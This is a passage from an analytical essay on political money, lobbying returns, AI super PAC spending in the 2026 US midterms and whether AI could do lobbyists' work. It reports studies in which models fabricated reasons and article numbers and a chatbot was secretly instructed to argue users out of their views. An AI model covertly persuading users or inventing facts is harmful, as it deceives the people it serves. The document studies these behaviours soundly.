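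Sorting comments by sentiment has limited legal use because it counts the people on each side. An agency most needs to find the significant points, including any that appear only once. A tool that correctly labeled the crucial comment in *Ohio v. EPA* as "opposed" would not have helped the agency answer it.

Software can also sort comments by substance. Fan and Yao's AI matching agreed closely with blind human judgement, in a test of 100 cases, about whether a comment addressed a particular requirement. A simpler method, which compared the wording of proposed and final rules, failed to separate changes of substance from editing. Tran and colleagues used a fast, cheap language model from 2025, which found about 90 per cent of the sentences in which commenters cited a source. Newer models would probably do better. Missing one citation in ten makes a researcher's average slightly less accurate,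 but an agency that misses one objection might miss the one that a court later considers essential.

Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules that agencies made with the help of AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decisions, and it's generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This problem seems more serious when agencies use AI to sort comments than when they use it to draft replies. If an official checks and adopts a drafted reply, a judge can at least assess the written reasons, but the agency may have no reasons to show if software wrongly discards a comment as trivial. Officials could reduce the risk by keeping records of how the software classified each comment and reading a sample of those it set aside, though a sample could easily miss a unique objection.

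In the simple model above, better answers would offset a larger number of objections. If AI helped an agency reduce the chance of a fatal mistake in each answer from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the agency could answer 500 objections at the same overall risk as 50 before. The agency would need officials with enough time and technical knowledge to check the software's work. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies process public comments.

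## How much policy does political money buy?

A federal agency can regulate only what Congress has authorised. A company that fears a new rule may therefore do better to block the law that would authorise it, or to help elect the legislators who will vote on that law. Both cost money, and political scientists have argued for decades about how much policy the money buys. One line of research finds large effects and another finds hardly any.

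### Meetings, tax breaks and the preferences of the rich

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, asking each to meet around a dozen local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All of the supporters had given money to political campaigns. The emails were identical except that those sent to 64 randomly chosen offices called the supporters donors, while the other 127 called them constituents.

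Kalla and Broockman report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that the representative or the chief of staff agreed to meet 12.5 per cent of the donor groups (about 8 of 64) and 2.4 per cent of the constituent groups (about 3 of 127). Donor groups didn't get more meetings overall (52 per cent got one, compared with 57 per cent of constituent groups), but they met more senior people.

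Random selection rules out the usual objection that politicians meet donors because they already agree with them. The emails never suggested that anyone had given to the representative being contacted, so a large donor to that representative's own campaign would probably get even more access. But the experiment measured access, not policy. Only nine of the 191 representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

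Research on tax comes closer to measuring policy itself. In 2004 Congress let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5 per cent instead of 35. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) identified 93 companies that together spent $283 million lobbying for the change and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for each dollar spent. Brian Richter and colleagues (2009) followed many companies from year to year and found that those that spent more on lobbying paid a lower tax rate the next year. They estimated the benefit at $6 to $20 for each extra dollar of lobbying.

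The $220 figure is better known than the other but less reliable. It counts the whole tax break as a return on lobbying, as if Congress would have done nothing otherwise. It also comes from a campaign that succeeded. If only one in ten such campaigns succeeded, the expected return would be $22, which is still enormous. And hundreds of companies used the tax break, so many benefited from lobbying that others had paid for.

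Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes, which pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, with the wishes of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups. A proposal that four in five affluent people supported became policy about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for one that only one in five supported. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the wishes of middle-income people made almost no difference.

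Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reexamined the same proposals and found that middle-income and rich majorities agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. This advantage is small, though the 185 may include some of the decisions that matter most to the rich. Neither study measured political money directly. Affluent people may get what they want because they donate, because they vote more, or because most politicians are affluent themselves.

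### Why is there so little money in politics?

If a dollar spent on influence earned $220, companies should keep spending more until the return fell to an ordinary level. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) pointed out that companies were spending far less than that. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the American elections of 2000, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. Most of the election money came from individuals in fairly small sums. The three researchers concluded that most donors give for the satisfaction of taking part, much as they might give to charity, and don't expect a law in return.

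They also reviewed studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote. According to Kalla and Broockman, more than three-quarters of those studies were inconclusive or pointed the other way. Part of the argument is now out of date. Legal limits kept most contributions small in 2000, but super PACs, which arrived in 2010, can take $25 million from one person.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues (2009) drew a random sample of 98 issues on which Washington lobbyists were working, interviewed people on every side, and followed each issue for up to four years. The money and staff on each side were a poor predictor of which side won. Nothing changed on about 60 per cent of the issues.

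That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because rich and poor groups were often on the same side, which makes the effect of wealth hard to see. More importantly, existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying. If an industry got the rules it wanted in 1985, it benefits every year they stay the same, but a study of policy *changes* in 1999 will find little sign of its influence.

### How can both be right?

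Some of the disagreement comes from how donors choose whom to fund, which can bias results in either direction, as Kalla and Broockman explain. If donors give to politicians who already agree with them, money looks powerful even if it changes nothing. It can also look useless even if it works, because donors may concentrate on doubtful politicians and leave safe allies alone. A threat to spend may also be enough to sway a politician, and threats don't appear in spending records. Kalla and Broockman compare the usual method to judging the role of guns in robbery only from robberies in which someone fires.

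The influence money buys also depends on the kind of decision. Few voters had a view on how to tax repatriated profits, and the companies faced little organised opposition. On an issue that fills the news, a legislator hears from voters, party leaders and rival lobbies, so one more donor adds little. Money should therefore buy the most influence over narrow provisions that few people notice, and in defence of existing rules, because a defender needs to block a change at only one stage of a long legislative process.

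Lobbying can be profitable even when its effect on policy is tiny. Karam Kang (2016) studied the energy industry's lobbying on all the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008. In her model, companies choose how much to spend according to what a bill is worth to them. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on a bill's chance of becoming law, but an average return of over 130 per cent.

Suppose, for example, that a bill is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. Nobody watching Congress would notice the difference, but the expected gain is $2.3 million, a 130 per cent profit on the lobbying. Meng and Rode estimate a far larger effect for the Waxman-Markey climate bill, a drop of 13 percentage points in its chance of passing, but that was one of the most heavily lobbied bills in American history.

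Kang's return, like those in most of these studies, is an average over all the money spent. A company deciding whether to spend more cares about what the next dollar will earn, and a sensible one stops when that dollar would earn back only about a dollar. Kulveit and colleagues' feedback loop between wealth and policy depends on this marginal return. High average returns therefore show that political spending can be a good investment, but not that the loop would run away.

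### The AI money of 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI money played a large part. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which had counted $72.3 million by 6 November. All the donors were individuals or human-run companies, so the elections tested what AI developers and their investors can buy.

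The money came from two opposed camps. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million.

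WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $20 million for a related non-profit, Public First Action, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, but has said they include employees of several other AI companies. The same article notes that both networks accept some regulation and differ most over whether federal law should override state law.

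The side that wanted more regulation spent more. Gage reports that the industry's side spent $27.9 million and its opponents spent $44.4 million, including spending by some smaller super PACs hostile to the big AI companies. These totals cover only spending for or against particular candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced over $140 million in donations by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

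Olson's theory would have predicted the reverse, with a few rich companies on one side and a scattered public on the other. But the public didn't organise this opposition alone, since much of the money came from people in the AI industry, who are also a small group with large stakes. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies. If so, a leading developer such as Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support it, though Anthropic's stated reasons concern safety.

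### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Stan reports that when Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That was about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

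Bores came second. Under the simple contest model, he would have been the favourite, because his side had almost two-thirds of the two networks' money. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't get a friendlier representative when its opponent lost. The group didn't boast about the result, and one critic, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), took its silence as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused Bores's defeat.

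Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, argued before the vote that a single junior member would have little effect on AI law. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she suggested that the network's real aim was to warn other candidates who might favour strict regulation. The cryptocurrency industry had done this in 2024, when it spent heavily to defeat a few opponents and made many others nervous.

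AI super PACs don't seem to have scared candidates out of criticizing technology companies in 2026. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, after only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted this result, but the change is too large for generous counting to explain. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a seat in the state senate. Deterrence is still hard to rule out, because nobody can count the politicians who quietly decided not to propose a bill.

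### Safe seats and real contests

After the New York primary, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other money went to candidates who were almost certain to win.

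A super PAC network's overall win record is close to meaningless when most of its candidates were already favourites. The clearest example in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) is Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, whose strategy Leading the Future copied. An industry newsletter, using a figure from Fairshake's spokesman, reported that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If Fairshake had had no influence and its candidates had won half of those 18 by chance, its record would still have been 90 per cent.

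White concluded that the AI super PACs had likewise won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. She writes that both industries described the results more favourably. Stan reports that Public First told reporters the election was "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had also lost its biggest fight, over Bores, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

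The losses are weak evidence too. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, describes one of the best Democratic results since Watergate, with victories in Kansas and Texas as well as South Carolina. A Republican was likely to lose in such a year with or without AI money. The most impressive record on the other side is weak evidence for the same reason. Gage notes that all 11 politicians targeted by two anti-industry super PACs lost. Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, reports that one of these groups, Tomorrow Together, had spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators. One of them, Jon Husted of Ohio, lost even though crypto super PACs had spent $64 million to keep his opponent out of the Senate.

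To measure the money's effect, a researcher would have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates in similar districts who didn't. Until someone does that, we can conclude from the midterms that AI money could not overcome a strong national swing, but not that it had no effect.

In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that Leading the Future may back candidates who are going to win simply to gain a few friends in Congress, where a few people are often enough to stop a law. The access experiment makes this plausible, because a donation that can't change who holds a seat may still get the donor access to the winner. If so, the money spent on sure winners, the cheapest part of the network's spending, could prove the most useful, which can be tested when Congress votes on AI.

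### What happens when voters notice?

Leading the Future rarely mentioned AI to voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology only as a way to "defeat China". The network's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on the advertisement before the primary, which Gober won. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised Ben McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA". The same donors paid for both messages. If money works best when few people are paying attention, avoiding the subject of AI makes sense.

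Opponents brought it up instead. In North Carolina, an advertisement attacked the Republican candidate Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's article, cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them. That figure is probably too high, because a rival super PAC paid for the poll and people readily disapprove of a donor when the candidate is hypothetical.

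In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both could be right, because someone who was already going to vote Democratic can sincerely call AI a major factor. The clearest sign that public attention hurt Leading the Future is that it received no new donations in the last full quarter before the election, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

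The network also kept some of its payments out of view. American Mission and Think Big each sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to a Delaware company, according to a complaint reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The two companies were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the super PACs had passed more than $30 million through them. Campaign finance reports still name the donors, but not who made the advertisements or ran the polls. Campaign Legal Center, which filed the complaint, suggests in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the contractors may have feared bad publicity, or trouble with politicians who expect them to work for only one party.

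Leading the Future has called its tactics legal, and nobody has established otherwise. The Federal Election Commission, which would have to decide, had too few members to act on the complaint. An automated company might not need the Delaware arrangement. If its own software wrote the advertisements, ran the polls and bought the airtime, it would have no contractors to hide, even under a rule that made campaigns name them.

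Publicity also tends to come late. Tech Oversight complains that the 2025 Republican budget gave technology companies research tax breaks they had spent years lobbying for. Democrats used this in attack advertisements in 2026, when the companies already had the money. Many other industries had wanted the same tax breaks, so the technology companies' lobbying wasn't the only pressure for them. Still, within two years the industry got a technical change to the tax code and lost its most visible election fights, which roughly fits the older research.

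### Donors with far more money

AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That was less than 0.5% of the American AI market's 2025 revenue of about $41 billion. If automated companies had annual sales of $10 trillion and gave the same share, they would give about $44 billion, nearly three times the roughly $16 billion that everyone together had raised for the 2026 elections.

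It isn't clear that AI-run companies could spend their money usefully on elections. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Voters already know which party they prefer. The effects were larger in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, and this may be why the AI networks spent most of their money there. Extra billions would soon run into the same limit, and the more an unpopular industry spends, the more likely voters are to hear about the spending.

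Lobbying has no such obvious ceiling, because its value rises with the amount at stake. In the invented example above, $1 million of lobbying was worth $2.3 million to a company with $500 million at stake in a bill. A company with $5 billion at stake would gain $23 million from the same work, so it would have good reason to do much more. Its opponents could match its lobbying only if they were organised.

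Falling lobbying costs could matter as much as rising profits. A provision worth $50 million to the company isn't worth $1 million of lobbying, since the expected gain is only $230,000. If AI did the same work for $100,000, the company would again earn a 130 per cent return. Tax codes, spending bills and agency rules contain thousands of provisions of about that size, many of which companies now leave alone because a lobbyist's time costs too much. Voters and reporters noticed two super PAC networks in 2026, but they would find it much harder to monitor a company that was lobbying on every line of the tax code at once.

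## How much of a lobbyist's work can AI do?

Lobbying on every line of the tax code would be profitable only if AI could do the work for far less than a lobbyist charges. Lobbyists find and analyse the bills that affect a client, draft letters and amendments, persuade and build relationships with officials, and organise supporters. AI can already do much of the reading and writing, and it persuades strangers by text better than skilled people do. Relationships are the hardest part to automate, and clients pay well for them. The tests so far concern AI that people have set to work. We can use them to estimate what tools an automated company would have, but not how it would choose to use them.

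### Finding bills and judging their effects

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) ran an early test with text-davinci-003, a language model that OpenAI had released two months before. He gave it the title, subjects and summary of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its own business. He then asked it whether the bill might matter to the company, and had it explain its answer and rate its confidence.

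The correct answer was no for 70.9 per cent of the 485 pairs of bills and companies, so a program that always answered no would have got that score. The model scored 75.1 per cent, only about 20 more correct answers. The previous version, text-davinci-002, had scored 52.2 per cent, much worse than always answering no. Nay took the improvement between versions as a sign that later models would do better still.

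Nay also had the model write to the sponsors of relevant bills. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, was about a bill requiring the government to negotiate the prices Medicare pays for medicines. The model's first draft warmly supported the negotiations, which few drug companies would do. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its requests instead of the real one. The second draft asked that negotiated prices take account of the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing. The model produced something like a lobbyist's letter only after a person spelled out what the company wanted, and in an automated company, software would have to work that out.

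*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of a similar task, in which models judged which kinds of organisation an AI policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. The best was a small model given extra training on past cases. On scales where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 for spotting who was affected and 0.85 for telling help from harm. Much larger models without the extra training did clearly worse. All of these models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what a company could now achieve. People would not get perfect scores either, since two people who judged 90 such cases agreed on only 72 per cent of them.

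A lobbyist also needs to know which bills are likely to pass. Le and colleagues tested whether AI could predict this, using 99 bills whose fate was already known. A model given only the text of each bill scored 0.80, where guessing would score 0.50. A crude rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress, where few AI bills become law, scored 0.86. Adding a record of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89. The politics around a bill can therefore matter more than its wording, and some of that politics is never publicly recorded.

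### Analysis and drafting

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six AI models descriptions of 15 proposed Romanian laws. Each model wrote the memorandum that officially explains why a law is needed, and another model compared the results with the real memoranda. The three best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness. They did well on routine laws, such as those implementing European Union directives. When a law had an unusual political origin, the models tended to make up plausible reasons for it. One of the three best also invented article numbers and got dates wrong.

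This was a small test, and an AI judge may miss errors that a Romanian lawyer would notice. The pattern still matters for lobbying because a lobbyist who wants to amend a bill needs to know who asked for the bill and what they would accept instead. An official could also lose trust in a lobbyist who uses an invented citation, although another program could check citations cheaply.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader measure of whether AI can do paid professional work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score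 rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, but the best agent still fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects. The index doesn't measure lobbying. Writing a policy briefing may be easier for a language model than the average freelance project, while planning a campaign over several months may be harder.

Machine-written letters were already good enough to get replies from politicians in 2020. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes an experiment that year in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest after the researchers gave it the students' letters to learn from. The emails took left- or right-wing positions on guns, reproductive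 rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.

Legislators replied to AI-written emails almost as often as to emails written by students. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports an overall gap of 2 percentage points in response rates, with no difference on three of the six issues. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, the students' emails did better on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the emails puzzled their readers, one of whom asked "Rebecca", who had claimed to be a single father, to confirm her name.

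A reply is weak evidence of influence, since an office can thank a constituent and ignore the request. An advocate quoted by Gothamist also said that legislators now spend more time reaching people through social media than by letter. The experiment shows that six years ago a machine could pass for a constituent, but a lobbyist also has to change what an official does.

### Persuading people who are listening

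The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

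Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues for the experiment and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI was still more persuasive than every human group. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
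|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This let it fit some 37 checkable claims into a conversation, compared with 12 under those limits. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

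That explanation makes the result less alarming for lobbying. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to type every argument as they debated. A human lobbyist can send an official a prepared briefing with 37 claims. AI's advantage in written briefings may therefore be its low cost more than its persuasiveness. An official also has staff who can check the claims, and may hear from the other side the same day.

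The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. This matters little if a committee votes next week, but a campaign that takes years would have to keep persuading the same people.

In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The stakes were far lower than in a legislator's vote, and the persuaders in all four experiments were strangers to their audience. Many officials already know and trust their lobbyists, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against such familiar persuaders.

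### Persuading people who aren't

AI is much less persuasive when it has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

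Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a small effect from covert persuasion, about a tenth the size of the effect from the open conversation.

Four in ten people assigned to the covert version never saw a mention of basic income, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. That explains only part of the covert version's weaker effect. People who did receive its arguments still changed their minds much less than those in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark has little room for detail. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

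Basic income was a favourable subject for the experiment because few Americans hold firm views on it. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. The result is most relevant to AI developers, which control widely used chatbots. A developer that used its chatbot to try to turn users against regulation might gain little and lose customers. An automated company in another industry usually wouldn't have a popular chatbot.

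Officials are a more promising audience than the general public because listening to lobbyists is part of their job. A lobbyist who gets a meeting can argue openly, as the AI did in the more successful conversations, so getting the meeting may be harder than persuading the official.

### Organising supporters

Open conversations can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the debating experiments, tested this on 14,779 people. It reports that talking to an AI model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The models' effects on opinion did not predict their effects on behaviour, so a campaign could not assume that the most convincing chatbot would collect the most signatures.

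A real campaign first has to get people to talk. CiviClick's campaign in Southern California produced roughly one email for every 25 people it contacted. If the same share agreed to a conversation, and a fifth of them signed because of it, a campaign would gain about eight signatures per thousand people contacted, or about 4,000 real supporters from half a million contacts. AI could make this affordable for many more campaigns, without the invented names that ruined the comments on net neutrality.

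### Simulated lobbyists

Experiments on sitting legislators are hard to arrange, so some researchers simulate legislatures instead. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated parliaments in which AI agents played legislators, civil servants and interest groups, and gave them 100 invented bills. The interest groups could brief up to 12 legislators on each bill, truthfully or not. They could then offer campaign money, which they paid only if the legislator voted as asked. Averaged over four language models, removing the interest groups changed the outcome of 17 per cent of the bills, compared with 29 per cent when party discipline was removed.

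The 17 per cent may not measure the power of lobbying even inside the simulation. Removing the committee stage changed 18 per cent of outcomes and removing the civil service changed 16 per cent. These similar figures could mean that much of the change was random, since AI agents can vote differently when the same simulation is run again.

With one model, legislators briefed only by a bill's winners supported it about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for those briefed only by its losers. The briefings may not have caused this gap. The interest groups knew each legislator's party position and how the bill would affect their district, so they may have briefed people who already agreed with them, as Hall and Deardorff say real lobbyists do.

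Le and colleagues found a reason to doubt that simulated officials respond to argument at all. In 121 cases, they compared what an AI agent did with and without a proposal from another agent. The agent took the action 5.8 per cent of the time with no proposal, 35.5 per cent after a full persuasive pitch, and 40.5 per cent when the researchers listed the action as an option without arguing for it. A simulated lobbyist can therefore seem persuasive just by mentioning an idea. This could become a practical weakness if officials let AI agents choose between policies, because a lobbyist would then only need to get an option onto the list.

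Simulations also miss how organisations deal with one another. Le and colleagues' agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other on an American research computing programme. In reality, the two companies contributed to the programme separately. Public records leave out much of the private negotiation behind a policy, so a simulation based on them lacks some of what an experienced lobbyist knows. The simulated officials also have no old colleagues and owe no favours.

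### What connections are worth

Many American lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress. When that member leaves office, the lobbyist knows as much about the law as before but has lost a contact in power. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used this to measure what the contact was worth. It used lobbying records from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists whose former boss had left Congress with others from the same party and chamber whose former boss had stayed.

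Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue after the senator left. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at about $182,000 a year for the typical former staff member. That figure counts the full value of contracts that several lobbyists may have shared, so it isn't the fall in one person's pay. The drop came within six months, and revenue was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. Revenue fell 36 per cent if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, but did not measurably fall if the senator had sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations. A general decline in the lobbyists' skill or effort would not produce this pattern.

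Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry over almost the same years. They treated a lobbyist's campaign donations as a sign of connections, and a narrow range of subjects as a sign of expertise. When a legislator changed committees, for example from health to defence, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on defence. Clients paid 8 to 10 per cent more for work by a team with a relevant connection, but only 3 to 5 per cent more if the team included a specialist in the subject. Estimates of the value of individual lobbyists showed no premium for specialists.

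Politicians still seemed to value expertise. About 17 per cent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 26 per cent of the specialists. Politicians apparently made more effort to hear from opponents who knew the subject.

Both studies measure what clients will pay for, not whether well-connected lobbyists get them better laws. What clients will pay for depends on scarcity as well as usefulness, so expert analysis may earn little extra because many people can supply it. If AI made it cheaper still, clients might spend even more of their money on connections. Lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the 24 per cent loss, although some of what remained probably came from their other contacts.

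### Hiring the people it lacks

An automated company could hire people for this part of the job. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues describe Washington lobbying as a market in which companies gain links to politicians by hiring those politicians' former staff. Software could find the bills, write the briefings and decide whom to approach, and a former Senate aide could make the calls. A company as large as those in Critch's stories could afford dozens of such people. It could also seek meetings through campaign donations, if the law allowed it to make them.

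Hiring human lobbyists would bring back some of the restraints that automation removes. A lobbyist would know what the company had asked for, and could refuse to do it, leak it or testify about it. Lobbyists also depend on officials' trust, so they have reason to avoid passing on claims they can't check. But a lobbyist who saw only one part of an automated company's campaign might find nothing to object to.

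The supply of connections is a firmer limit. A senator has only so many former aides and so many hours for meetings. If thousands of automated companies wanted the same introductions, they would drive up the price without increasing the supply. AI could do a lobbyist's desk work and free up time for clients, but the senator would have no more time for meetings.

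## Can a company with no human in charge lawfully lobby and spend on elections?

A company run entirely by software could probably lobby and spend on elections lawfully in the United States. American law allows companies to hire former Senate aides, write to the aides' old bosses and buy political advertisements, and it seldom matters who or what makes a company's decisions. An automated company might not have to report its lobbying, because the main disclosure law defines a lobbyist as a human being.

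### Could such a company exist?

People can already own a company and leave its decisions to software, but some formal posts must still be held by a person. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Directors also have a duty to oversee the business, though they might meet it by reading the software's reports and usually taking its advice.

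A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. Its owners, called members, run it under a private contract known as an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an LLC can operate without members. A founder sets one up as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which a particular piece of software determines what the company does. The founder then transfers the software and hardware to the company and resigns. The company can still own property, make contracts and go to court, but nobody inside it can overrule the software.

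The obvious obstacle is that several states have based their LLC laws on a uniform act that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that this rule isn't on the act's list of provisions that an operating agreement can't override. A founder could therefore override it in the agreement. Only one state would need to allow this, since courts elsewhere generally decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

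Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, thinks courts would refuse to allow this. New York's law, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same law lets an LLC survive in some circumstances after its last member has gone. Both scholars were predicting what judges would do. Bayern's reply is a good answer for a family company waiting for an heir to take over, but it is weaker evidence that legislators meant to let a company exist for ever without members.

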